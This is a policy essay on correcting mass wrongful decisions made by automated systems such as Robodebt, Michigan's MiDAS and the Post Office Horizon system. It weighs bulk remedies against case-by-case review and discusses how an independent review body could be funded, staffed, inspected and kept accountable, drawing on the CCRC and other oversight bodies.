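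Many of them can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, or A$1,000 if the government took none of their money, or no more than they really owed. Those in the A$1,000 group must show they suffered some loss. Anyone who wants more must have their losses assessed. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives March 2027 as the expected end of the fixed payments, and mid-2028 as the start of individually assessed payments. Someone who received a false debt in 2015 could therefore wait 13 years for full compensation.

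Michigan's agency reviewed its fraud findings instead of cancelling them all. It looked at 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 and reversed about 70%, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). It reversed 85% of the findings that MiDAS, its fraud detection system, had made alone, and 44% of those where MiDAS had started the case and then passed it to an investigator. The investigators may have prevented some mistakes, but they may also have had different kinds of cases.

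The agency refunded US$20.8 million, but many people were owed no refund because it had not yet collected anything from them. A court later approved a settlement for people whose money the state had seized. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that only 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people claimed. A bulk remedy that requires a claim form can therefore miss more than half of the people eligible for it.

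### People who had already appealed

All three bulk corrections left out some people who had used the proper route. The Post Office Act excludes convictions if the Court of Appeal had already upheld them or refused to hear an appeal. The government counted 19 people whose only convictions were of this kind. They can still try to appeal again. As Tierney points out, the Act could clear someone whose case the CCRC had refused to refer, but not someone whose case it had referred and whose appeal then failed.

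In Australia, Manthorpe found that some people still owed Robodebt debts in April 2021 because a tribunal had upheld them using averaged income. Michigan reviewed only cases that nobody had appealed. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) reported in October that some people were still contesting their cases, two months after the agency announced its review was complete.

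Governments made these exclusions to avoid overruling judges. But a judge who upheld a debt without knowing about the fault has not really considered it. A review body could send all such cases back to the court or tribunal together, with its findings about the system. People who had appealed would wait a little longer than the others but would still have a chance of a correction.

### When is it better to correct everyone?

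Michigan's figures make it possible to compare reviewing every case with cancelling them all. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *H* the harm of leaving a wrong decision in place, *W* the cost of cancelling a correct one, and *c* the cost of checking a case. The average cost per case is:

- **Leave the decisions alone:** *p* × *H*
- **Cancel them all:** (1 − *p*) × *W*
- **Check each one:** *c*

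Suppose each penalty is $1,000, so cancelling a correct one costs the state $1,000. Suppose a false accusation of fraud counts as three times as bad, at $3,000, and a check costs $200 and always gets the right answer. These values are invented, but the first two error rates are Michigan's:

| Share wrong | Leave alone | Cancel all | Check each | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (MiDAS alone) | $2,550 | $150 | $200 | Cancel all |
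| 44% (with an investigator) | $1,320 | $560 | $200 | Check each |
| 5% (for comparison) | $150 | $950 | $200 | Leave alone |

On these values, the state should have cancelled the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone. Cancelling them would also have removed about 6,000 people's correct penalties, assuming one case each, but it could have reversed about 34,000 wrong findings up to two years earlier. A random sample of 300 cases from each group would have been enough to tell the groups apart. In the last row, "leave alone" should only mean not reopening cases automatically. Anyone with evidence of an error could still apply.

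The result depends heavily on the values used. If checking cost $600 a case, cancelling would be cheapest for the second group too. The calculation also doesn't suit decisions where a mistaken reversal, such as giving back a gun licence, could hurt someone else.

### Objections to reopening settled decisions

Tierney thinks Parliament "crossed a constitutional line" by quashing convictions, which it had never done before. He would have preferred mass appeals that prosecutors did not oppose, with the Attorney General acting for people who had died or did not want to take part. An appeal court would then have publicly cleared each wrongly convicted person. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, had told MPs that the courts "could cope" with the appeals. Graham Zellick, the former CCRC chair, also opposed the legislation in *Post Office litigation* (2024).

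Chalk answered that innocent people were dying while they waited. The government also argued, in the explanatory notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024), that the Act was "wholly exceptional" and that officials could apply its criteria without using judgement. Tierney doubted that the criteria were so clear, and officials did wrongly rule out 30 people, which suggests that he was right. But he accepts that under his plan, convictions would have stood until someone identified them.

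This objection is much weaker for most AI-driven decisions. No court has considered them, so a legislature or review body that tells an agency to cancel them is not overruling a judge.

A bulk remedy can also benefit people who don't deserve it. Cowe (2024), a criminal barrister, writes in *When I Use a Word, It Means Just What I Want* that the Post Office Act cleared "a factually guilty minority". The government partly addressed this by requiring people who claimed compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence. The Justice Gap reports that a false statement could count as fraud. The requirement protects the compensation money, but the guilty people still have clean records.

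Governments already let people keep small overpayments when recovering them would cost too much. Australia decided to stop pursuing accidental welfare debts of up to A$250, and expected this to affect about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26, according to its finance minister, Katy Gallagher. Collecting such a debt often costs more than the debt is worth.

People and organisations also rely on old decisions. A lender that has closed its accounts for 2024 does not want to recalculate them in 2031, and a successful job applicant needs to know that the job is hers. Finality therefore deserves some weight, but it should protect people more than the organisation that made the mistake. The body could leave the successful applicant in her job and make the employer compensate the person it wrongly rejected. It could also limit claims for money to ten years, unless the deployer hid the fault.

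A strict time limit can exclude many victims. Michigan's agency first estimated that MiDAS had affected more than 40,000 people. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the lawsuit to people whose money the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015, which helped reduce the number eligible to 8,205. The state had used MiDAS for more than a year before that date.

Some people gain from an error. Suppose one of Dana's colleagues earns £1,300 in June by working extra shifts, but receives only £1,000 on his one payday that month. The software counts the £1,000 and pays him a benefit he isn't legally entitled to. If Dana's successful complaint led the agency to bill him, he would be paying for a mistake he had no reason to notice. The agency should correct his future payments but not reclaim past overpayments, unless he caused the error or knew about it.

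Manthorpe found that a Robodebt refund did not stop the agency from calculating a debt for the same period by a lawful method and demanding money again. He recommended that the agency either tell people this could happen or announce that it would not do it. In the 2026 settlement, the government agreed not to reclaim what it had paid under the first settlement. Without such protection, people might be afraid to ask for a review.

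Deployers may respond to all this by abandoning useful systems, but the two welfare agencies did not go that far. Michigan's agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone and confirmed the change in a legal agreement, but kept new procedures for identifying possible fraud (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). In 2021 the Australian Government rejected a call to end its income checks and continued them without relying on averaging alone.

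Public agencies have to check claims somehow, so their behavior may not predict what a small lender would do. The lender might go back to a loan officer whose decisions were worse but harder to audit. A review body should therefore compare a faulty system with whatever would replace it. If the home-care model fails mainly for people with one rare condition, the body could order human assessments for them and allow the model for everyone else.

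## What would keep it independent and accountable?

Suppose the review body finds that Ines's agency has wrongly accused 4,000 people of fraud. The minister responsible for the agency faces a large bill and bad headlines. She can't order the body to withdraw its finding, but she may have other ways to make the next one less likely:

| Part of independence | What the minister could do |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Decline to renew the chair's term |
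| Money | Freeze the budget while applications rise |
| Staff | Set pay too low to attract anyone who can test a model |
| Legal powers | Narrow the list of systems the body may inspect |
| Freedom from the institution under review | Move the body into the department that runs the agency |

A law that simply declared the body independent would prevent none of this.

### Choosing and removing the leaders

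The monarch appoints the CCRC's leaders on the Prime Minister's recommendation, and the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg points out that only the King can remove them. Helen Pitcher, the chair, still lost her job in January 2025 without the King acting. Her response to Andrew Malkinson's acquittal had drawn heavy criticism, but the CCRC's board decided that she should stay. The Lord Chancellor, who heads the Ministry of Justice, then set up a panel of three, which concluded by a majority that she should go. She resigned and said she had been "scapegoated".

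The panel found that she had failed to inspire confidence in the CCRC and had not sufficiently challenged the chief executive, Karen Kneller. MPs later decided that Kneller could not continue either, and she resigned in July 2025. So this may be an example of accountability working. But in May 2025 the House of Commons Justice Committee complained that the ministry had not shown the panel's report even to the CCRC's board, and the public had seen only leaked or quoted extracts. Outsiders cannot easily tell a justified removal from a political one if they cannot read the reasons.

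Ministers have also put pressure directly on a chair. The Parole Board decides whether prisoners are safe to release, and in 2018 a judge ruled that the justice secretary, David Gauke, should not have pressed its chair to resign. Civil Service World's *Judge rules it was unacceptable for David Gauke to pressurise Parole Board* reports that the judge also declared that the board members' short and precarious terms failed "the test of objective independence".

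After the CCRC refused his application, Gary Warner made a similar argument about its commissioners, whose terms the ministry had cut from five years to three, but he lost. *Divisional Court dismisses challenge to apparent independence of the CCRC* (2020), by No5, the barristers' chambers that represented the CCRC, explains that the judges thought three years was secure enough because reappointment depended on the CCRC's own appraisals and a proper public process. They also accepted that the CCRC does not make judicial decisions in the way the Parole Board does. An AI review body that could reverse decisions itself would be more like the Parole Board, so its members would probably need stronger protection than the CCRC's commissioners.

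Canada's new commission will have some of that protection. Its members can serve for up to seven years, and the government must try to stagger their terms so that no more than half end in the same calendar year, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada takes next step toward independent reviews of wrongful convictions* (2026). A government that disliked the commission's decisions would therefore find it hard to replace most of its members at once. Limiting members to a single long term would protect them more, since they would have no reason to please the minister near the end of it.

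A government can also weaken a body by leaving posts empty, intentionally or not. The CCRC had no chair for almost five months after Pitcher left. The Justice Gap reported that the CCRC also had nine commissioners for almost two years, although the law requires at least 11. The ministry blames the number of people it must consult about each appointment. A simple safeguard would be to let members stay until their successors arrive.

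### Money, pay and time

The Ministry of Justice funds the CCRC through an annual grant. It also runs the courts and prisons, so it has an interest in how many convictions turn out to be wrong. The ministry told the House of Commons Justice Committee that it takes no part in casework decisions or in how the CCRC spends its money. It had also raised the budget by 38% between 2021–22 and 2025–26. But the committee concluded that cuts in earlier decades must have had a lasting effect on the CCRC's investigations, according to Wired-Gov. A ministry can limit how many cases a commission is able to investigate properly by underfunding it, even without interfering in any particular case.

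The ministry has affected the commissioners more directly. Until 2012 they received salaries, pensions and sick pay. Commissioners appointed since 2017 get a daily fee, with no pension or sick pay, according to The Justice Gap's *Will new CCRC commissioner appointments satisfy critics?* (2026). The CCRC's annual report dates the change to 2019. Warner's lawyers quoted minutes from April 2016 in which the CCRC's board was "extremely concerned" about the new terms, and said the minister had overruled it. The fee was £358 a day, when a judge in one of the lower tribunals got £502. The ministry raised the fee to £460 in 2024.

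Commissioners also work far fewer days. In 2014 they provided the equivalent of 8.8 full-time posts, but by the end of 2024–25 nine commissioners provided only 1.8. At 220 working days a year, 1.8 posts come to 396 days. The CCRC completed 1,480 cases that year, which leaves about two hours of a commissioner's time for each. The figure may be a little higher because administrators close some applications themselves, but meetings also take up some of commissioners' time. With 8.8 posts and about 1,400 cases, commissioners would have had well over a day for each.

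HMCPSI found that group leaders had filled the gap. That matters for independence because group leaders are employees with managers. The law gives the decisions to commissioners because commissioners are not employees. A commissioner with two hours has to rely heavily on the file staff have prepared.

It is harder to show that the change caused wrongful refusals. The CCRC first turned Malkinson down in 2012, before the daily fees. Its referrals almost quadrupled between 2016–17, when the new terms were coming in, and 2025–26, when all its commissioners were on them. According to The Justice Gap, the judges in Warner's case called the CCRC's relationship with the ministry from 2016 to 2018 "very poor", "even dysfunctional". But they thought it had since recovered, and that a fair-minded observer would see no real possibility of bias. They also noted that the CCRC had firmly rejected some of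 the government's recommendations.

The government had a reasonable argument for another of its changes, shrinking the CCRC's board. In 2017 the board had 19 members, including all the commissioners. A government review found that it kept returning to the same topics, such as the commissioners' own terms and reappointments, and recommended a smaller board. Critics replied that Parliament had meant commissioners to run the organisation. The number of commissioners on the board has since changed more than once, from three to seven in 2025 and then to four in 2026. An AI review body could avoid some of this argument by having its members decide cases and leaving its buildings and budgets to managers.

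### The Baird review

When the government appointed Vera Baird as interim chair of the CCRC in June 2025, it asked her to review the whole organisation, including its governance, its use of the real possibility test and the role of commissioners. MPs wanted her to assess whether the CCRC had enough money. The ministry instead asked her an easier question, whether the CCRC gave value for money "within its existing funding envelope", though she could still argue for more funding.

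HMCPSI's inspection was the central part of Baird's review. According to the CCRC, in July 2026 she hoped to send her report to the Lord Chancellor before Parliament's summer break. There was no sign of a published version by early December, so it isn't known whether she wants to bring back salaried commissioners or change the CCRC's relationship with the ministry. The CCRC has put off writing its next long-term plan until it knows the outcome.

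Baird has taken on casework herself, which she believes no previous chair did, and will require group leaders to check every statement of reasons before it reaches a commissioner. The six newest commissioners include two doctors and a former director of the human rights group Liberty. Campaigners in the 1990s wanted commissioners with a record of challenging official accounts, and Matt Foot of APPEAL was "not convinced at all" that the new six had one.

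The obvious weakness of the arrangement is that Baird is reviewing an organisation she leads, and she reports to the government that decides how long she stays. It has extended her term by a year, to December 2027. Nothing suggests that this has influenced her, and an insider at the CCRC can learn things that a visitor would miss. But her conclusions about the ministry would carry more weight if Parliament had commissioned the review.

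### When prosecutors review their own convictions

Many American prosecutors have conviction integrity units, which re-examine cases that their own offices won. Such a unit already has the prosecution's file, and a judge is likely to listen when prosecutors admit a mistake. But the unit's standards depend on whoever runs the office.

Cook County, which includes Chicago, for example, elects its chief prosecutor, the state's attorney. Chicago Justice Project's *The Conviction Integrity Unit Under Eileen O'Neill Burke*, a podcast from a group that campaigns for open records, credits about 250 exonerations to Kim Foxx's time in the post. O'Neill Burke succeeded her in December 2024. Over roughly the next 18 months, the conviction integrity unit exonerated almost nobody, and the few early exonerations came from cases begun under Foxx. The office has indicated that it is unlikely to support overturning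 a conviction without definitive proof, such as DNA.

Few of the unit's cases involve DNA that could settle the case. More often, they depend on a forced confession or a witness who has recanted. Under the new approach, a prisoner with a strong case of this kind may be turned down, although Foxx's office might have agreed to release them.

The fall in numbers exaggerates the change, though. Dan Hinkel, a reporter who has investigated the unit, explains on the podcast that most of its exonerations involved one corrupt police sergeant, Ronald Watts, who was accused of planting drugs and guns on people. The total would have fallen once prosecutors had worked through the Watts cases, whoever was in charge. Defence lawyers called these cases "low-hanging fruit" because Watts had already gone to federal prison. Foxx responded by asking why nobody else had pursued them.

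The National Registry of Exonerations, which tracks conviction integrity units across the United States, has listed many that have never recorded an exoneration. Some work in small counties that may have had few wrongful convictions to find, and some were new when the registry counted them. Still, having a unit does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

A bank or benefit agency could set up an internal team like this for its AI-driven decisions. The team could start testing the model the same day and might correct many mistakes before an outside body had obtained the files. But a new chief executive could close the team or raise its standard of proof. The CCRC's test may be too strict, but only Parliament can change it.

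### Bodies paid for by those they judge

Meta's Oversight Board reviews some of the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the board through a trust so that the company can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million.

The Oversight Board has ruled against Meta in most of the cases it has decided, which is good evidence that Meta's funding has not bought favourable rulings. It isn't conclusive, because the board chooses a small number of difficult cases, where mistakes are more likely. Meta has to follow the board's ruling on a particular post, but it can reject the board's advice about its rules, which affect far more people. In January 2025 Meta announced major changes to its policies on fact-checking and hate speech, and the board later criticised it for rushing them.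 Meta also decides whether to add money to the board's trust when it runs low.

The EU's dispute bodies for social media are funded differently, through case fees that platforms pay, while users pay little or nothing. The Digital Services Act requires the bodies to be financially independent of the platforms and forbids linking their members' pay to the outcome of a case. Appeals Centre Europe also got its start-up money from the Oversight Board's trust, so some of its money originally came from Meta.

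These fees could even bias a dispute body against the platforms. Users choose the body, and a platform can't refuse to pay just because it would have preferred another. A body with a reputation for siding with users might therefore attract more cases and income. Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate can't show whether it is biased, since users choose which decisions to dispute. A better test would be to give the same 200 disputes to two bodies with different funding sources, without telling either about the other.

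Neither example gives much support to the simplest theory of capture, that a review body rules in favor of whoever funds it. The danger seems greater in the rules about which cases a body may hear, what evidence it gets and whether anyone has to act on its findings. Funding a body through a levy on deployers might therefore be safe if they had no say in those rules.

### Who checks the reviewer?

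A review body can be independent of ministers and companies and still do poor work. In 2015, MPs concluded that the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) was performing reasonably well. Andrew Malkinson, who had been wrongly convicted, was still in prison at the time, three years after the CCRC had rejected his application.

The CCRC had other checks, but none of them involved outsiders regularly reading its refusals. Government auditors examined its accounts and management, and gave it only a "limited" rating for 2025–26 because many of the previous year's problems remained. The CCRC closed 56 complaints in 2025–26 and upheld five, at least in part. Inspectors regularly visit nearly every other criminal justice agency, but nobody inspected the CCRC's casework until 2026.

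The courts have not filled this gap. In six years, they gave no permission for judicial review of a CCRC decision. The decisions may have been sound, but judicial review mainly tests whether a decision was lawful and rational, so a refusal can pass even if the case was badly investigated. The threat of a court case does have some effect. In 2025–26, applicants or their lawyers wrote to the CCRC about possible claims in 25 cases, and it reopened two without a judge's involvement.

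Regular inspection would be an improvement. The 2026 inspection depended on Baird's invitation and the CCRC's money. The chief inspector told Rozenberg that if Baird had rejected the recommendations, they would have had a "very honest conversation". A less cooperative chair could have ended that conversation, or never invited the inspectors. The law could require an AI review body to be inspected every three years, at Parliament's expense. The inspectors would choose the files, including the final decisions that HMCPSI left out.

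Published reasons would let many more people look for mistakes. Section 23 of the Criminal Appeal Act restricts what the CCRC may disclose from its files. MPs asked for Baird's review to consider the effect of this restriction, and the ministry agreed that she should recommend a change if the restriction was making the CCRC less effective. An AI body could publish a short, anonymous summary of every refusal, naming the system and the fault it had looked for. A lawyer whose client is paid every four weeks could then find out that the body had examined the same software but hadn't checked how it handled paydays.

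The body would also need to control when it publishes. Chris Henley gave the CCRC the final draft of his report on the Malkinson case in April 2024. The ministry concluded that publication should wait until after the election that followed, partly because the report could harm the CCRC's reputation. The Cabinet Office agreed, and the report came out in July. The delay was short and followed the general rules for public bodies. But a report on a faulty benefit system could matter a great deal to voters, and the department responsible for the system shouldn't decide whether they see it before they vote.

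Random re-review would test the investigations themselves. Each year an outside team could reopen 100 refusals and make its own enquiries. If 2% of all refusals were wrong, and the team could recognise every mistake, it would have an 87% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Reviewing 100 cases at the CCRC's average of £7,200 each would cost £720,000, or about 7% of the CCRC's annual spending. Thorough reviews cost more than the average, so a small body might have to review only 50. The review team should not report to the managers whose work it checks, and it should publish its results even when it finds nothing.

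Deployers need a check too, or they could ignore findings as Robodebt's managers ignored the tribunal. The law could give them 60 days to accept a finding and set a date for correcting it, or publish their reasons for refusing. British governments already have a similar custom of answering parliamentary committees within two months. The ministry met that deadline after MPs criticised the CCRC's leadership, and agreed to give the panel's report on Pitcher to the board, but on several other points it said only that Baird would consider them. A duty to answer therefore needs a means of enforcement, such as the review body's right to take an unconvincing reply to a tribunal.

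### A levy or a vote in Parliament?

The best argument for a levy is that the organisations using these systems should pay for correcting their mistakes. The income would grow as they automated more decisions. If deployers made 50 million significant decisions a year and paid 20p for each, the levy would raise £10 million, about what the CCRC spends. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service already gets its money from the firms it judges, through a levy and case fees. Parliament should fix the formula, because if deployers negotiated the rate every year, they could punish the body by pushing for a lower one.

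The case for parliamentary funding is strong when the government itself uses the AI system. A levy on a benefit agency would only move public money around, and a minister might still control the total. Parliament could instead vote the review body a five-year budget that doesn't pass through any department whose systems it reviews. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, is funded through a parliamentary commission for much the same reason. The weakness is that the body would compete with hospitals and schools for money, and people wronged by software are rarely an organised group of voters.

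### Should engineers be able to return to industry?

The body would need people who know how companies build and test models, and it would struggle to match what those companies pay. The CCRC already lists the difficulty of attracting good investigators among its most serious risks, and its median salary is about £41,500. An experienced machine-learning engineer can earn several times that. Few engineers would apply if joining the body meant leaving the industry for good. Those who came for two or three years would bring recent knowledge, such as where a provider is likely to keep its old model versions.

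An engineer who hopes to work for a provider next year has a reason not to upset it. Even if she is honest, she might accept the company's explanation a little too soon, which would be almost impossible to prove. This is the best argument for hiring permanent staff and training them, even if they start with less experience.

A narrow restriction would probably work better than a general ban. The engineer who tested Ines's fraud model could be barred from working for its provider for two years but free to work elsewhere. She could be paid if she lost a job because of the restriction. A permanent colleague could also check her conclusions. Long careers in one institution also cause problems. The Cook County unit, for example, relies on career prosecutors to recognise prosecutors' mistakes.

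### A new body or new powers for an old one?

Expanding an existing regulator would be faster than creating a new one, because it already has offices, lawyers and a complaints system. Canada's review commission is still recruiting its first commissioners two years after Parliament created it. In the UK, the natural candidate is the Information Commission, which enforces data protection law and so already deals with automated decisions.

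The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September 2026, after an investigation into the conduct of the former commissioner, who has left. On 26 November the government opened a wider review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026), Monaghan will examine how the Commission handles concerns people raise and its relationship with its sponsoring department. She is expected to report in early 2027.

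It would be sensible to read Monaghan's findings before giving the commission a large new job. They may also help anyone designing a new body, which could develop the same problems. The review doesn't mean that the organisation is bad at enforcing data protection law, and the earlier investigation concerned one person. The old office gave its powers to a single commissioner, so a complaint about that person was unusually disruptive. A board of seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive now leads the commission.

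The best argument for a new body is that an existing regulator may have to investigate its own mistakes. Suppose the Information Commission had looked at Ines's fraud model in 2025 and found nothing wrong. If thousands of flatmates then complained, it could not uphold their complaints without admitting that it had missed the fault. A separate body would have no earlier decision to defend, and it could spend all its money on reopening cases rather than also having to investigate data leaks and nuisance calls.

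A separate body might also persuade more people to come forward. Under Canada's present system, in which prisoners apply to the justice minister, the government received only 236 completed applications in 24 years, or about ten a year. The CCRC received 1,841 in 2025–26. The comparison is rough, because the CCRC serves a larger population, accepts complaints about sentences, and counts applications that Canada might treat as incomplete. But a gap that wide suggests that many Canadians with a possible case never applied. Ines's flatmate, who assumed that the agency was right and paid, might be just as unlikely to write to another government office he had never heard of, so a new body would have to spend some of its money on finding people like him.
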